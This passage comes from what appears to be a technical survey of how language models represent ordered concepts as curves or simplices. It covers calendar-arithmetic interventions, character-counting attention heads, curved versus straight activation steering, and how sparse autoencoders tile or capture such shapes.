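|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex, straight path | 0.42 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Flat circle, straight path | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.14 to −0.22 |
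| Flat circle, path along the circle | 0.22 | 0.90 | −0.62 to −1 |

Halfway along a straight path from Monday to Thursday in the simplex, those two days tie and no other day comes close. At the same point on a straight path across a flat circle, Tuesday and Wednesday lead Monday by only 0.15, compared with 0.68 halfway along the arc. The straight path across a flat circle therefore still passes the days in calendar order.

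If a curve bends through many dimensions, however, vectors for distant days can be nearly perpendicular, and the straight path between them gives much the same result as in a simplex. If the output jumps from Monday to Thursday on a straight path, this is evidence against a flat circle but not against equal spacing.

Curved paths can also mislead. Researchers usually draw the curve through the average activation for each day, in calendar order. The path from Monday to Thursday would therefore pass through Tuesday and Wednesday in that order even if all seven days were equally far apart.

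### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues found circles for days of the week and months by grouping SAE directions that had high cosine similarity to each other. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for shapes in the principal components. The days and months were in calendar order around the circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

They then measured how easily each group's feature splits into simpler ones, using two-dimensional projections. One measure rotates the plane and estimates how much one coordinate reveals about the other, taking the lowest value over all angles. It is zero for a normal distribution but not for a circle, where one coordinate always narrows the other down to two values. The other measure finds the narrow straight band that contains the largest share of the points:

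$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Bigl(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Bigr),$$

where f is a point in the plane, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. If two equally common features never occur together, at least half the points lie in one band, because one of the features is zero there. For points spread evenly around a circle, the share is only about 0.22. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on the two measures combined.

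This ranking does not rule out a simplex. A flat slice through a seven-cornered simplex can contain six of the corners, so the full shape splits easily. Its projection onto a plane may still look like a ring. The calendar order is better evidence, because seven points placed at random around a ring have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, and twelve have a chance of about 1 in 20 million.

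To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so a visible circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

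The edit applied to the token for the starting day. Within the first five principal components, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, and moved the activation to the position of another day. They replaced everything outside the plane with the average over all prompts. With the notation simplified, the edited activation is

$$x^* = \bar x + A\,\bigl(p(\text{new day}) - \bar p\bigr),$$

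where x̄ is the average activation, p̄ is its position in the plane, p(new day) is the new position on the circle, and the matrix A turns a change of position into a change of activation. At that token, only the two coordinates in the plane still indicated a particular day.

After the circle edit in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the answer that matched the new day outscored the original answer by 2.58 on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. When the edit used the plane from the SAE, the difference was 2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1. In the early layers of both models, the circle edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where Mistral copies the starting day to the last token.

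That near-equality is hard to reconcile with equal spacing. Seven equidistant days need six dimensions, so a two-dimensional edit would carry over, on average, only a third of the contrast between two days. For twelve equidistant months, it would carry over two elevenths. If the scores changed in proportion, the circle edit would have had a much weaker effect than a full replacement. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because a partial edit could still have nearly the full effect if the model's response levels off.

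Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral. The answer depended mostly on the angle, which they take as evidence that the angle encodes the day. However, the model would also divide the plane into wedges if it read the day by taking inner products with seven fixed directions. To look for continuity, they plotted activations from layer 30 of 32 for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and found them shifted towards the neighbouring day, but they did not intervene on these activations. The steps that Gupta and colleagues saw in layer 2 of Llama are evidence against continuity. There is good evidence that models calculate with the circular order of the days, but much less that early layers use the positions between days.

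### Counting characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studies how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Tokens do not come with character counts, so the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

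The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95 percent of their variation. If the counts had been equally spaced, six components would have explained 4 percent. The cosine between two counts' vectors was high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts farther apart, and positive again for counts still farther apart. The team attributes this pattern to packing a strongly bent curve into few dimensions. A linear formula recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, but, as with historical years, this does not mean that the counts lie on a straight line.

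Attention heads compare the current count with the line width. A head multiplies the vectors at two positions by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results. Here, one vector comes from the current token and encodes the count i, and the other comes from an earlier line break and encodes the width k. On a flat circle, a simplification of the real six-dimensional curve, a head that rotates one set of vectors by a fixed angle computes

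$$\text{score} = \cos\bigl(\omega\,(k - i - \delta)\bigr),$$

where ω is the angle per character and δ is the offset from the rotation. Provided the range of counts fits within one turn, the score peaks when exactly δ characters remain, whatever the line width.

A single dimension would not be enough to detect that a line is almost full. The score would be a multiple of the character count times the line width, which is 2,250 for 45 characters in a line of 50 and 15,000 for 100 characters in a line of 150. The second line would score far higher, although it has 50 characters left and the first has only 5.

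Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform such a rotation. Before the rotation, the highest cosine between a count and a width was about 0.25, and the best matches were between equal numbers. Afterward, the highest cosine was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. The model needs several of these heads with different offsets, because one head's output was similar whether 5 or 17 characters remained. Together, the heads' outputs form a curve that represents the number of characters left and lies mostly in two dimensions.

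In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91 percent of the time.

Equally spaced counts could also support the comparison, since a matrix can match 150 perpendicular count vectors with 150 perpendicular width vectors at any offset. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this arrangement would waste dimensions and work poorly under noise. The task therefore rules out a single straight line but not a simplex, and the evidence against a simplex comes from the measured dimension.

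Two edits tested whether the six dimensions matter. Deleting them from an early layer clearly increased the prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The other edit used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". The team subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count,

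$$x^* = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to switch the prediction between a line break and the word. This swap would work for any arrangement of the averages, so the evidence that the model uses the curve's shape comes mainly from the rotation.

The team also built a "visual illusion" by inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to computer code. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break then also attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect. Those that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and many of them also drew the heads' attention. This supports the account of how the heads work, but not the account of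 the curve. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not openly available, so outsiders cannot repeat the edits on the same model.

### Inferring a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied activations that represent a whole probability distribution, rather than a single value such as a calendar day or character count. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and compared the model's predictions for the next number with that distribution. Each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in this model, which makes the comparison easy. After about 100 numbers, the predictions had roughly the right mean and standard deviation.

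The activations formed a bent curve when the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation was fixed at 100. They formed another when the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 and the mean was fixed at 500. Both curves lie on a surface whose coordinates are the mean and standard deviation.

Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards the average activation for 700. Along a straight path, the predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much too large. Along a smooth curve through the average activations for intermediate means, the predictions stayed much closer to the intended distribution. But the model's predictions also widened without steering when the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

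The bend is not a necessary consequence of the task. Under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log probability of a number n is

$$\log p(n) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n - \frac{n^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

For a fixed standard deviation σ, the log-probability of each number under a normal distribution changes linearly with the mean μ, apart from a term that is the same for every number. The model's scores are inner products with its final state, so if we ignore the normalisation before the output, final states on a straight line could produce every mean with the correct spread. For example, averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, would give exactly a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The curve is therefore a finding about how Llama represents the distribution.

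The researchers also tried to predict the whole surface from its two curves. Starting from a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they added the shift for a new mean and the shift for a new spread:

$$\tilde c(\mu,\sigma) = c(500,100) + \bigl[c(\mu,100) - c(500,100)\bigr] + \bigl[c(500,\sigma) - c(500,100)\bigr],$$

where c is the average activation. The predicted points missed the measured ones. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the mean and the spread interact, which counts against treating them as two independent features that simply add up.

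A flat surface of final states would also fail this test, so the failure is not evidence that the surface is curved. The term μ/σ² in the formula above means that shifting the mean by 200 must tilt the scores four times as steeply at a standard deviation of 50 as at 100. The steering experiment is better evidence of curvature.

Steering with linear classifiers only partly worked. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish nine means and steered with the direction it learned for each one. Moving along the difference between the directions for 300 and 700 again distorted the predictions. Following a smooth path through all the directions preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500. The experiments cover only numerical prompts, and the researchers note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

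### Steering along fitted curves

Wurgaft and colleagues, many of whom work at Goodfire, as Sarfati and colleagues do, ran the most extensive comparison of curved and straight steering. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve through the corresponding output probabilities. To move the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activation with 50 successive points along either the activation curve or a straight line.

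Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* presents this as a reason to replace straight steering.

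Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, without requiring those activations to lie near the internal curve. The table shows how far the outputs deviated from the output curve under each steering method, and how well the optimised path and the straight path matched the internal curve.

| | Departure from output curve, curved steering | Departure from output curve, straight steering | Match with internal curve, optimised path (R²) | Match with internal curve, straight path (R²) |
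|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved steering gave more typical outputs in every task, and the optimised paths bent in the same direction as the curves. But we would expect much of this even if the answers were equally spaced. The internal curve passes through the average activation for every answer, and the output curve passes through the matching outputs, so curved steering must repeatedly return to typical outputs. The optimised path must also pass through activations that produce each intermediate answer, which bends it away from the straight line.

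Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for letters and ages, but equal spacing would also produce this result. If neighbouring answers are equally far apart in both spaces, both distances are proportional to the number of steps between answers. The correlation would be perfect even if both curves connected the days in alphabetical order.

Straight-line distances between activations are more informative, because in a regular simplex they would all be equal. Their correlation with distances along the output curve was 0.89 for weekdays, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The weekdays therefore have a clear circular order. We would expect the low value for ages if ages a few years apart were already almost as far from each other as ages many years apart. The jumps on straight paths also suggest a strongly bent curve or nearly equal spacing, not a flat circle.

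The choice of layer also matters. Goodfire stresses that internal and output geometry need not match, but some agreement is likely at layer 28 because it is close to the output of this 32-layer model. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues saw steps at layer 2 but smooth changes at layer 28.

Wurgaft and colleagues also assigned words with no natural order to the points of a grid and prompted the model with a long random walk on it, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. The activations took on the shape of the grid. Steering along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that direction and barely changed it in the other. The model could not have learned this grid from word statistics in its training data, but it could have inferred it from which words follow each other in the prompt.

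Goodfire's simplest demonstration uses a small image model of a car in a valley. An encoder turns each picture into a vector of 64 numbers, and a recurrent network predicts the next picture from one picture and an action. The vectors form a curve along which the car's position changes. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering in a straight line produced garbled pictures and made the car jump. Goodfire attributes some of the jumps to straight paths that cross a distant part of the curve, which makes the car appear at the position represented there.

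The pictures are direct evidence that the decoder depends on the curve. The numerical comparison is weaker evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the output probabilities for the car's position from the distances between activations, so the two geometries are related by definition. The model is also tiny and learned only from a simulation of one car, so it is a poor guide to how a language model stores concepts.

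*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), by a group from Martian, Harvard University and Thoughtworks, provides independent support. The group objects that curve fitting requires labelled averages and assumptions about whether the curve closes. Their method instead learns distances between activations from differences in the model's outputs. It reached the intended answer in all four tasks of an arithmetic benchmark. Its paths were more natural than those of other methods when there were few possible answers, which is a narrower advantage than Wurgaft and colleagues report. Because the method learns from outputs, it shows that useful curved paths exist, but not that ordinary activations lie on them.

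### Where straight directions work well

A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations, such as the average for texts that refuse a request and the average for texts that comply. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists successful uses of such vectors for refusal, personality, factuality and uncertainty, and Goodfire itself calls linear methods "surprisingly powerful". It is not clear exactly why they work. For a concept with a single opposite, *Belief Dynamics* argues that, under certain assumptions, all directions that raise the odds of the concept over its opposite are parallel, so one vector is enough.

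This success is compatible with curved shapes, because refusal has no sequence of intermediate values that a straight path could skip. For ordered concepts, the curved and straight paths in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues end at the same activation, so both give the same result when only the final answer, such as "Friday", matters. Between the endpoints, the paths differ more over longer distances. On a circle of months, the straight midpoint between January and February lies inside the circle by only 3 percent of the radius. The figure is 29 percent between January and April, and between January and July the midpoint is at the centre.

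In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested curved steering on traits such as power-seeking in two small chat models. They mapped each activation to polynomial combinations of its entries, up to degree two or three, and moved in a straight line in that new space. Mapping the result back gave a curved path through the original activations. For many traits, this changed behaviour more effectively than straight steering. On artificial data, where they could set the curvature, the advantage was greatest for strongly curved shapes.

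Raval and colleagues' direct evidence that real activation spaces are curved is less convincing. They trained a network to compress the activations, then divided distances measured through its decoder by straight-line distances between the compressed codes. They took ratios far from 1 as a sign of distortion. But if the decoder only enlarged a flat space fivefold, every ratio would be 5, so the ratio can reflect the scale of the compressed codes as well as curvature.

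### What a by-product account cannot explain

Intervening on the circle redirected the answers of Mistral and Llama when it was the only remaining information about the starting day at that token, so these models must use it. Word statistics could produce the other evidence even if the model made no use of the shapes. GPT-2 has circles although it cannot do the calendar arithmetic, and most of the agreement between fitted curves and outputs would appear anyway, since related words have similar activations and similar probabilities.

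The character counts are even harder to explain as a by-product. The model has to compute them from token lengths, and its attention heads rotate the resulting curve by offsets suited to comparing the count with the line width. Goodfire reports a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, where an addition mechanism uses circular representations of numbers. These circles and curves hold quantities for a calculation, so they are better described as value-coding features than as separate labels.

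The two main experiments support different conclusions about how much a model depends on its shape. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because other parts might also encode the day and interfere with the edit. Their result shows that the circle is enough to determine the day, but an unedited model may also use other information. Gurnee and colleagues deleted only the character-count dimensions, and the model became worse at predicting line breaks, so nothing else in the activation fully made up for the loss.

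## What sparse autoencoders recover from each geometry

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept, such as weekdays or character counts, and then looked for its shape. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can search activations without choosing a concept first, and Engels and colleagues used them to find the circles of weekdays and months. But an SAE describes every activation as a sum of separate directions, so it can break a smooth curve into features that look unrelated.

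### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Researchers call each entry in the list, with its strength z_i and its learned direction d_i, a latent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) prefers this word to "feature" because a latent may not match any feature of the model. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

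$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active latents. The directions must have length one. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction and halve every strength, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

The penalty also pushes strengths down even when the same latents stay active. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. BatchTopK SAEs apply this limit on average across a batch of activations, so an activation with more content can use more latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, and mostly aimed for 64 to 256 active latents at a time.

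A sparse autoencoder (SAE) suits a model whose features are separate directions. If an activation is the sum of five nearly perpendicular feature directions, five latents can reconstruct it, and an SAE with one latent per feature scores well on both reconstruction and sparsity. But neither term measures how the directions are arranged. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovering a particular structure as a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity.

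### The same latents from a simplex and a circle

If the twelve months form a regular simplex, the best list of latents has one per month, and any two of their directions have a cosine of −0.09. If the months lie on a flat circle instead, one latent per month still reconstructs each month exactly. The twelve latents respond to the same texts as before, so their labels would be identical. Only their directions differ, with a cosine of 0.87 for neighbouring months and −1 for opposite ones. This difference can shrink if the loop bends through many dimensions, because neighbouring months may then be nearly perpendicular, as in the simplex.

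No particular number of latents is the natural choice for a continuous circle. The table shows the results of covering a unit circle centred on the origin with evenly spaced latents.

| Latents | Cosine between neighbours | Average total strength for exact reconstruction | Variation lost if only one latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 5% |
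| 12 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

A latent's strength cannot be negative, so the circle needs at least three latents. Three can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active at a time, and their directions are then the corners of a regular simplex. Equally spaced latents can therefore come from a circle.

Additional latents lower the total strength, and therefore the penalty. If only one latent may be active, they also lower the reconstruction error. In both cases, an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by dividing the circle more finely.

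### The arrangement of learned directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) first searched the directions that SAEs had learned from Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for pairs of related words, such as countries and their capitals. Differences in word length distorted the parallelograms there, and the shapes became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups. Some of this improvement is built in, because the method uses the relation labels. The search did not find comparably clear parallelograms among the SAE directions themselves.

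The evidence for larger groups is stronger. Li and colleagues used 50,000 documents to record which of about 16,000 latents were active within the same 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by this co-occurrence alone and compared the groups with clusters of similar directions. The match was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The match is too far above the shuffled average to be due to chance, but it may not be close, because with 16,000 latents even a weak tendency would be many standard deviations above that average.

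Li and colleagues also computed how much the directions vary along each principal component. The variation fell roughly as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first and last layers studied. At those rates, the hundredth component has about 11 percent of the first component's variation in layer 12 and about a third in the outer layers. Directions spread evenly over a hypersphere would vary about equally along all components, so the full set is not evenly spread. However, clusters of separate features could produce this pattern without any curves.

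*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition does not explain the geometric structure among SAE features, because it allows almost any arrangement of nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel's main evidence is that the directions for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. If they were merely similar, that would show only that the days are related. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions also contain detailed groupings, which random placement would not produce. Mendel suspects that there are other such structures and that circles are just the easiest to notice, because they are flat and researchers already knew them from networks that do modular addition.

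Mendel considers three ways to fill the gap. Each shape may have its own explanation with no general theory, a general theory of placement may supplement superposition, or a new theory may replace superposition. To support the last option, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and about other boats. An SAE could find both clusters, although they would only result from how the space is organised. Later work by Karkada and by Prieto provides part of a theory of placement by deriving loops and clusters from word statistics. Prieto's constructive interference works with one fixed direction per word.

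The angles between features also affect a model's answers. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) constructed 32 directions in two Llama models, each from a scale between opposites such as "soft" and "hard". They compared the positions of 360 words along these directions with ratings on the same scales from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 across the scales. When people rated words similarly on two scales, the directions for those scales were also similar. Three principal components explained over 45 percent of the variation among the directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and over 33 percent in the 70-billion-parameter model. They would explain 9 percent if the directions were perpendicular.

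Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the activation of a word along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on another. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, could make "soft" a more likely description. The higher the cosine between the two directions, the larger this side effect was, so treating these properties as independent would give wrong predictions. The experiment represents each property as a straight direction, so the result is evidence against nearly perpendicular features but not for curves. The directions also come from chosen word pairs, and an SAE might divide the same properties differently.

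### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define precisely what it would mean for an SAE to recover a curved shape M. An SAE captures M to within ε if a fixed group S of latents is enough to reconstruct every point x on it:

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,d_i\Bigr\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in M.$$

The number of latents in the group can be at most the number of dimensions of the flat space containing the shape, which is two for a flat circle. The same latents are then used together everywhere on the shape, and their strengths change smoothly from point to point.

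If an SAE uses more latents to represent the shape, each latent can act as a detector for one region. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and compare the latents to place cells, which each fire when an animal is in a particular location. In the extreme form, called shattering, only one or a few latents are active at any point, and their regions hardly overlap. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the shape.

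Their recovery theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose k learned directions span the flat space around the shape, and no two directions in the entire list have a cosine larger in size than μ. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs the shape with an error of at most λ, an idealised decoder with the same directions captures the shape with an error of the order of λ. The limit on the cosine is 0.33 for a flat circle but only 0.09 for a curve that spans six dimensions. A list of 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would already contain a pair with a cosine of about 0.09. Fine tiling also violates the condition, because neighbouring directions are so similar.

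The theorem assumes that the right group of directions exists and does not show that training would produce it. The idealised decoder also replaces the trained encoder with a procedure that picks the best-matching directions one by one and can give them negative strengths. A trained SAE cannot use negative strengths, so two latents can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions, not a full circle centred on the origin.

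To test what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, placed at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four shapes, plus slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. For each shape, they kept only the few directions that best spanned it and measured how much of the shape's true contribution the SAE still reconstructed.

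Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated shapes, and with many more, the shapes became diluted. But the latents formed the clearest groups when about 8 to 16 were active. This range fits the definition of capture better, since four shapes need about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents allow only one per shape.

The benchmark is also easier than a language model because its 48 shapes together need about 126 dimensions and just fit into the 128 available without superposition.

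### Fragmented curves in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues collected layer 19 activations from Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures, ages, dates and other graded concepts. In PCA plots, the weekdays formed a circle, the years a helix and the colours a bowl-shaped surface. They compared five types of SAE and analysed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activations. No type captured the shapes compactly. As the researchers added latents one at a time, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the shape spans, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime.

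An SAE can divide a curve among several latents, as it did with the years. Some latents responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together, they specify a year much as its written digits do, so an SAE can reconstruct the years accurately without any latent for the passage of time.

The same team tested whether the shapes affect the model's output. They sorted a concept's activations by value, averaged them within five to ten bins, and moved an activation in small straight steps from one average to the next. For temperatures, the probabilities of words like "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly and in order. This shows that the model uses the information in these activations. But, as with the curved paths of Wurgaft and colleagues, equally spaced averages would also produce ordered outputs. The team steered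 with averages of activations and did not test whether SAE latents would work as well.

Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs and found that the learned directions matched poorly, but the latents' responses to points on a particular shape matched much better. The shape is therefore more reproducible than the individual directions an SAE uses to describe it. We would expect this from the example of three latents on a circle, since we could rotate the triangle by any angle and still reconstruct every point.

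### Regrouping latents by co-activation

If many latents share a curve, researchers have to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine between their directions, but this can fail. Latents that capture a shape may be perpendicular to one another, and distant tiles on a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

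$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$

The field h_i accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j, controlling for all the others. Latents that capture a shape together have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it have negative couplings because they exclude each other. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether a few principal components explain most of the variation in each group.

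In a test with nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, as did the simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Cosines did not separate them. The test was small, but the full method also found groups for temperature, colour and political bias in an SAE with 32,768 latents. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, since latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

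Negative couplings cannot distinguish a shattered loop from a simplex. If each month had its own direction and the months were equally far apart, the twelve latents would still have negative couplings, because most mentions are of a single month. The method would correctly group them, but the couplings would not show whether January is closer to February than to July.

### A curve that looks like a list of unrelated features

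Researchers often label each latent by showing a language model the texts that activate it. These labels can make a curve hard to see even when the SAE reconstructs it well. Goodfire describes a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with the ending "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire", and lists 23 latents that reconstruct it. The labels describe such things as words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in headings, legal terms such as "Petitioner", and human evolutionary history.

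Of the 23 labels, 17 concern words or fragments that contain the letters "or", so Goodfire exaggerates slightly in describing the pieces as apparently unrelated. A careful reader might guess that the latents share a spelling, but no label mentions rhyme, and nothing in the list puts the words in order.

The SAE would produce a similar list if the model stored many separate features, so its output alone cannot settle the dispute about geometry. Researchers also have to measure the distances between activations or check whether positions between two latents have a meaning. Bhalla and colleagues add that tiling may explain why steering with a single latent often works poorly, since its direction fits only one part of the curve.

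### When one curve takes up most of the latents

Tiling could also prevent an SAE from finding rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. A feature with a single direction needs only one latent, while a feature that forms a curve may benefit from thousands. Training should add another latent to a common curve whenever this lowers the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

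Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to n^−β. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so additional tiles remain useful for a long time. The number of features D that an SAE with N latents discovers then grows as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta,\\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha.\end{cases}$$

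For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents would recover only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curved shape and all others were separate directions, an SAE with 100 million latents recovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the curved shape.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered it. When they used shapes whose points also varied in distance from the origin, from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs did not cover them with latents in this way, and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that a latent switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold. A threshold that selects a narrow arc of vectors at one length selects a much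 wider arc of longer vectors.

Lengths would vary in a language model if how strongly it represented "month" depended on how much a passage concerned a month. Michaud and colleagues do not know the true frequencies or shapes of features in language models, so they leave open whether large SAEs waste latents in this way.

### Learning groups of directions

Several newer methods learn groups of directions and limit the number of active groups. A group can then use several coordinates at once to describe a circle or surface, without a separate penalty for each one.

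Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a theoretical reason for the change. If a feature of length t fills part of a d-dimensional space, and an SAE may use only k < d latents for it at a time, the number of latents needed for an error of at most ε grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

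If only one latent can be active at a time, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many latents for a two-dimensional feature and at least on the order of 100,000 times as many for a six-dimensional one. If d latents can be active at once, d latents are enough for a d-dimensional feature. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a penalty on total strength still favours additional directions, as in the table for the circle. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, but in a test with artificial 16-dimensional features, reducing a TopK SAE's active latents from 64 to 32 raised the average number of latents per feature from 32 to 647.

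Their own method, SASA, learned 4,096 groups of six directions from GPT-2 and used 20 groups at a time. They compared it with conventional SAEs that had the same total number of directions and the same number of active coordinates.

| | SASA | Conventional SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Absorption for families such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% at best |
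| Correct identification of the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

Absorption measures how far other latents replace the ones that should represent a concept. SASA fragmented concepts less, but its reconstructions were slightly worse and its groups were harder to describe in words. The test of family members allowed each method at most six directions, too few to give each of the twelve months its own latent, so the test favours compact representations.

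In Mistral 7B, a single SASA group contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. Deleting the part of an activation in this group's space reduced the probability that the model would name any month from 86 percent to 41 percent. This shows that the group matters for naming months, but it does not test whether the model uses their order. SASA is also biased against large simplices. A group of six directions can hold at most seven equidistant points, so it could not represent twelve months as a regular simplex even if the model did.

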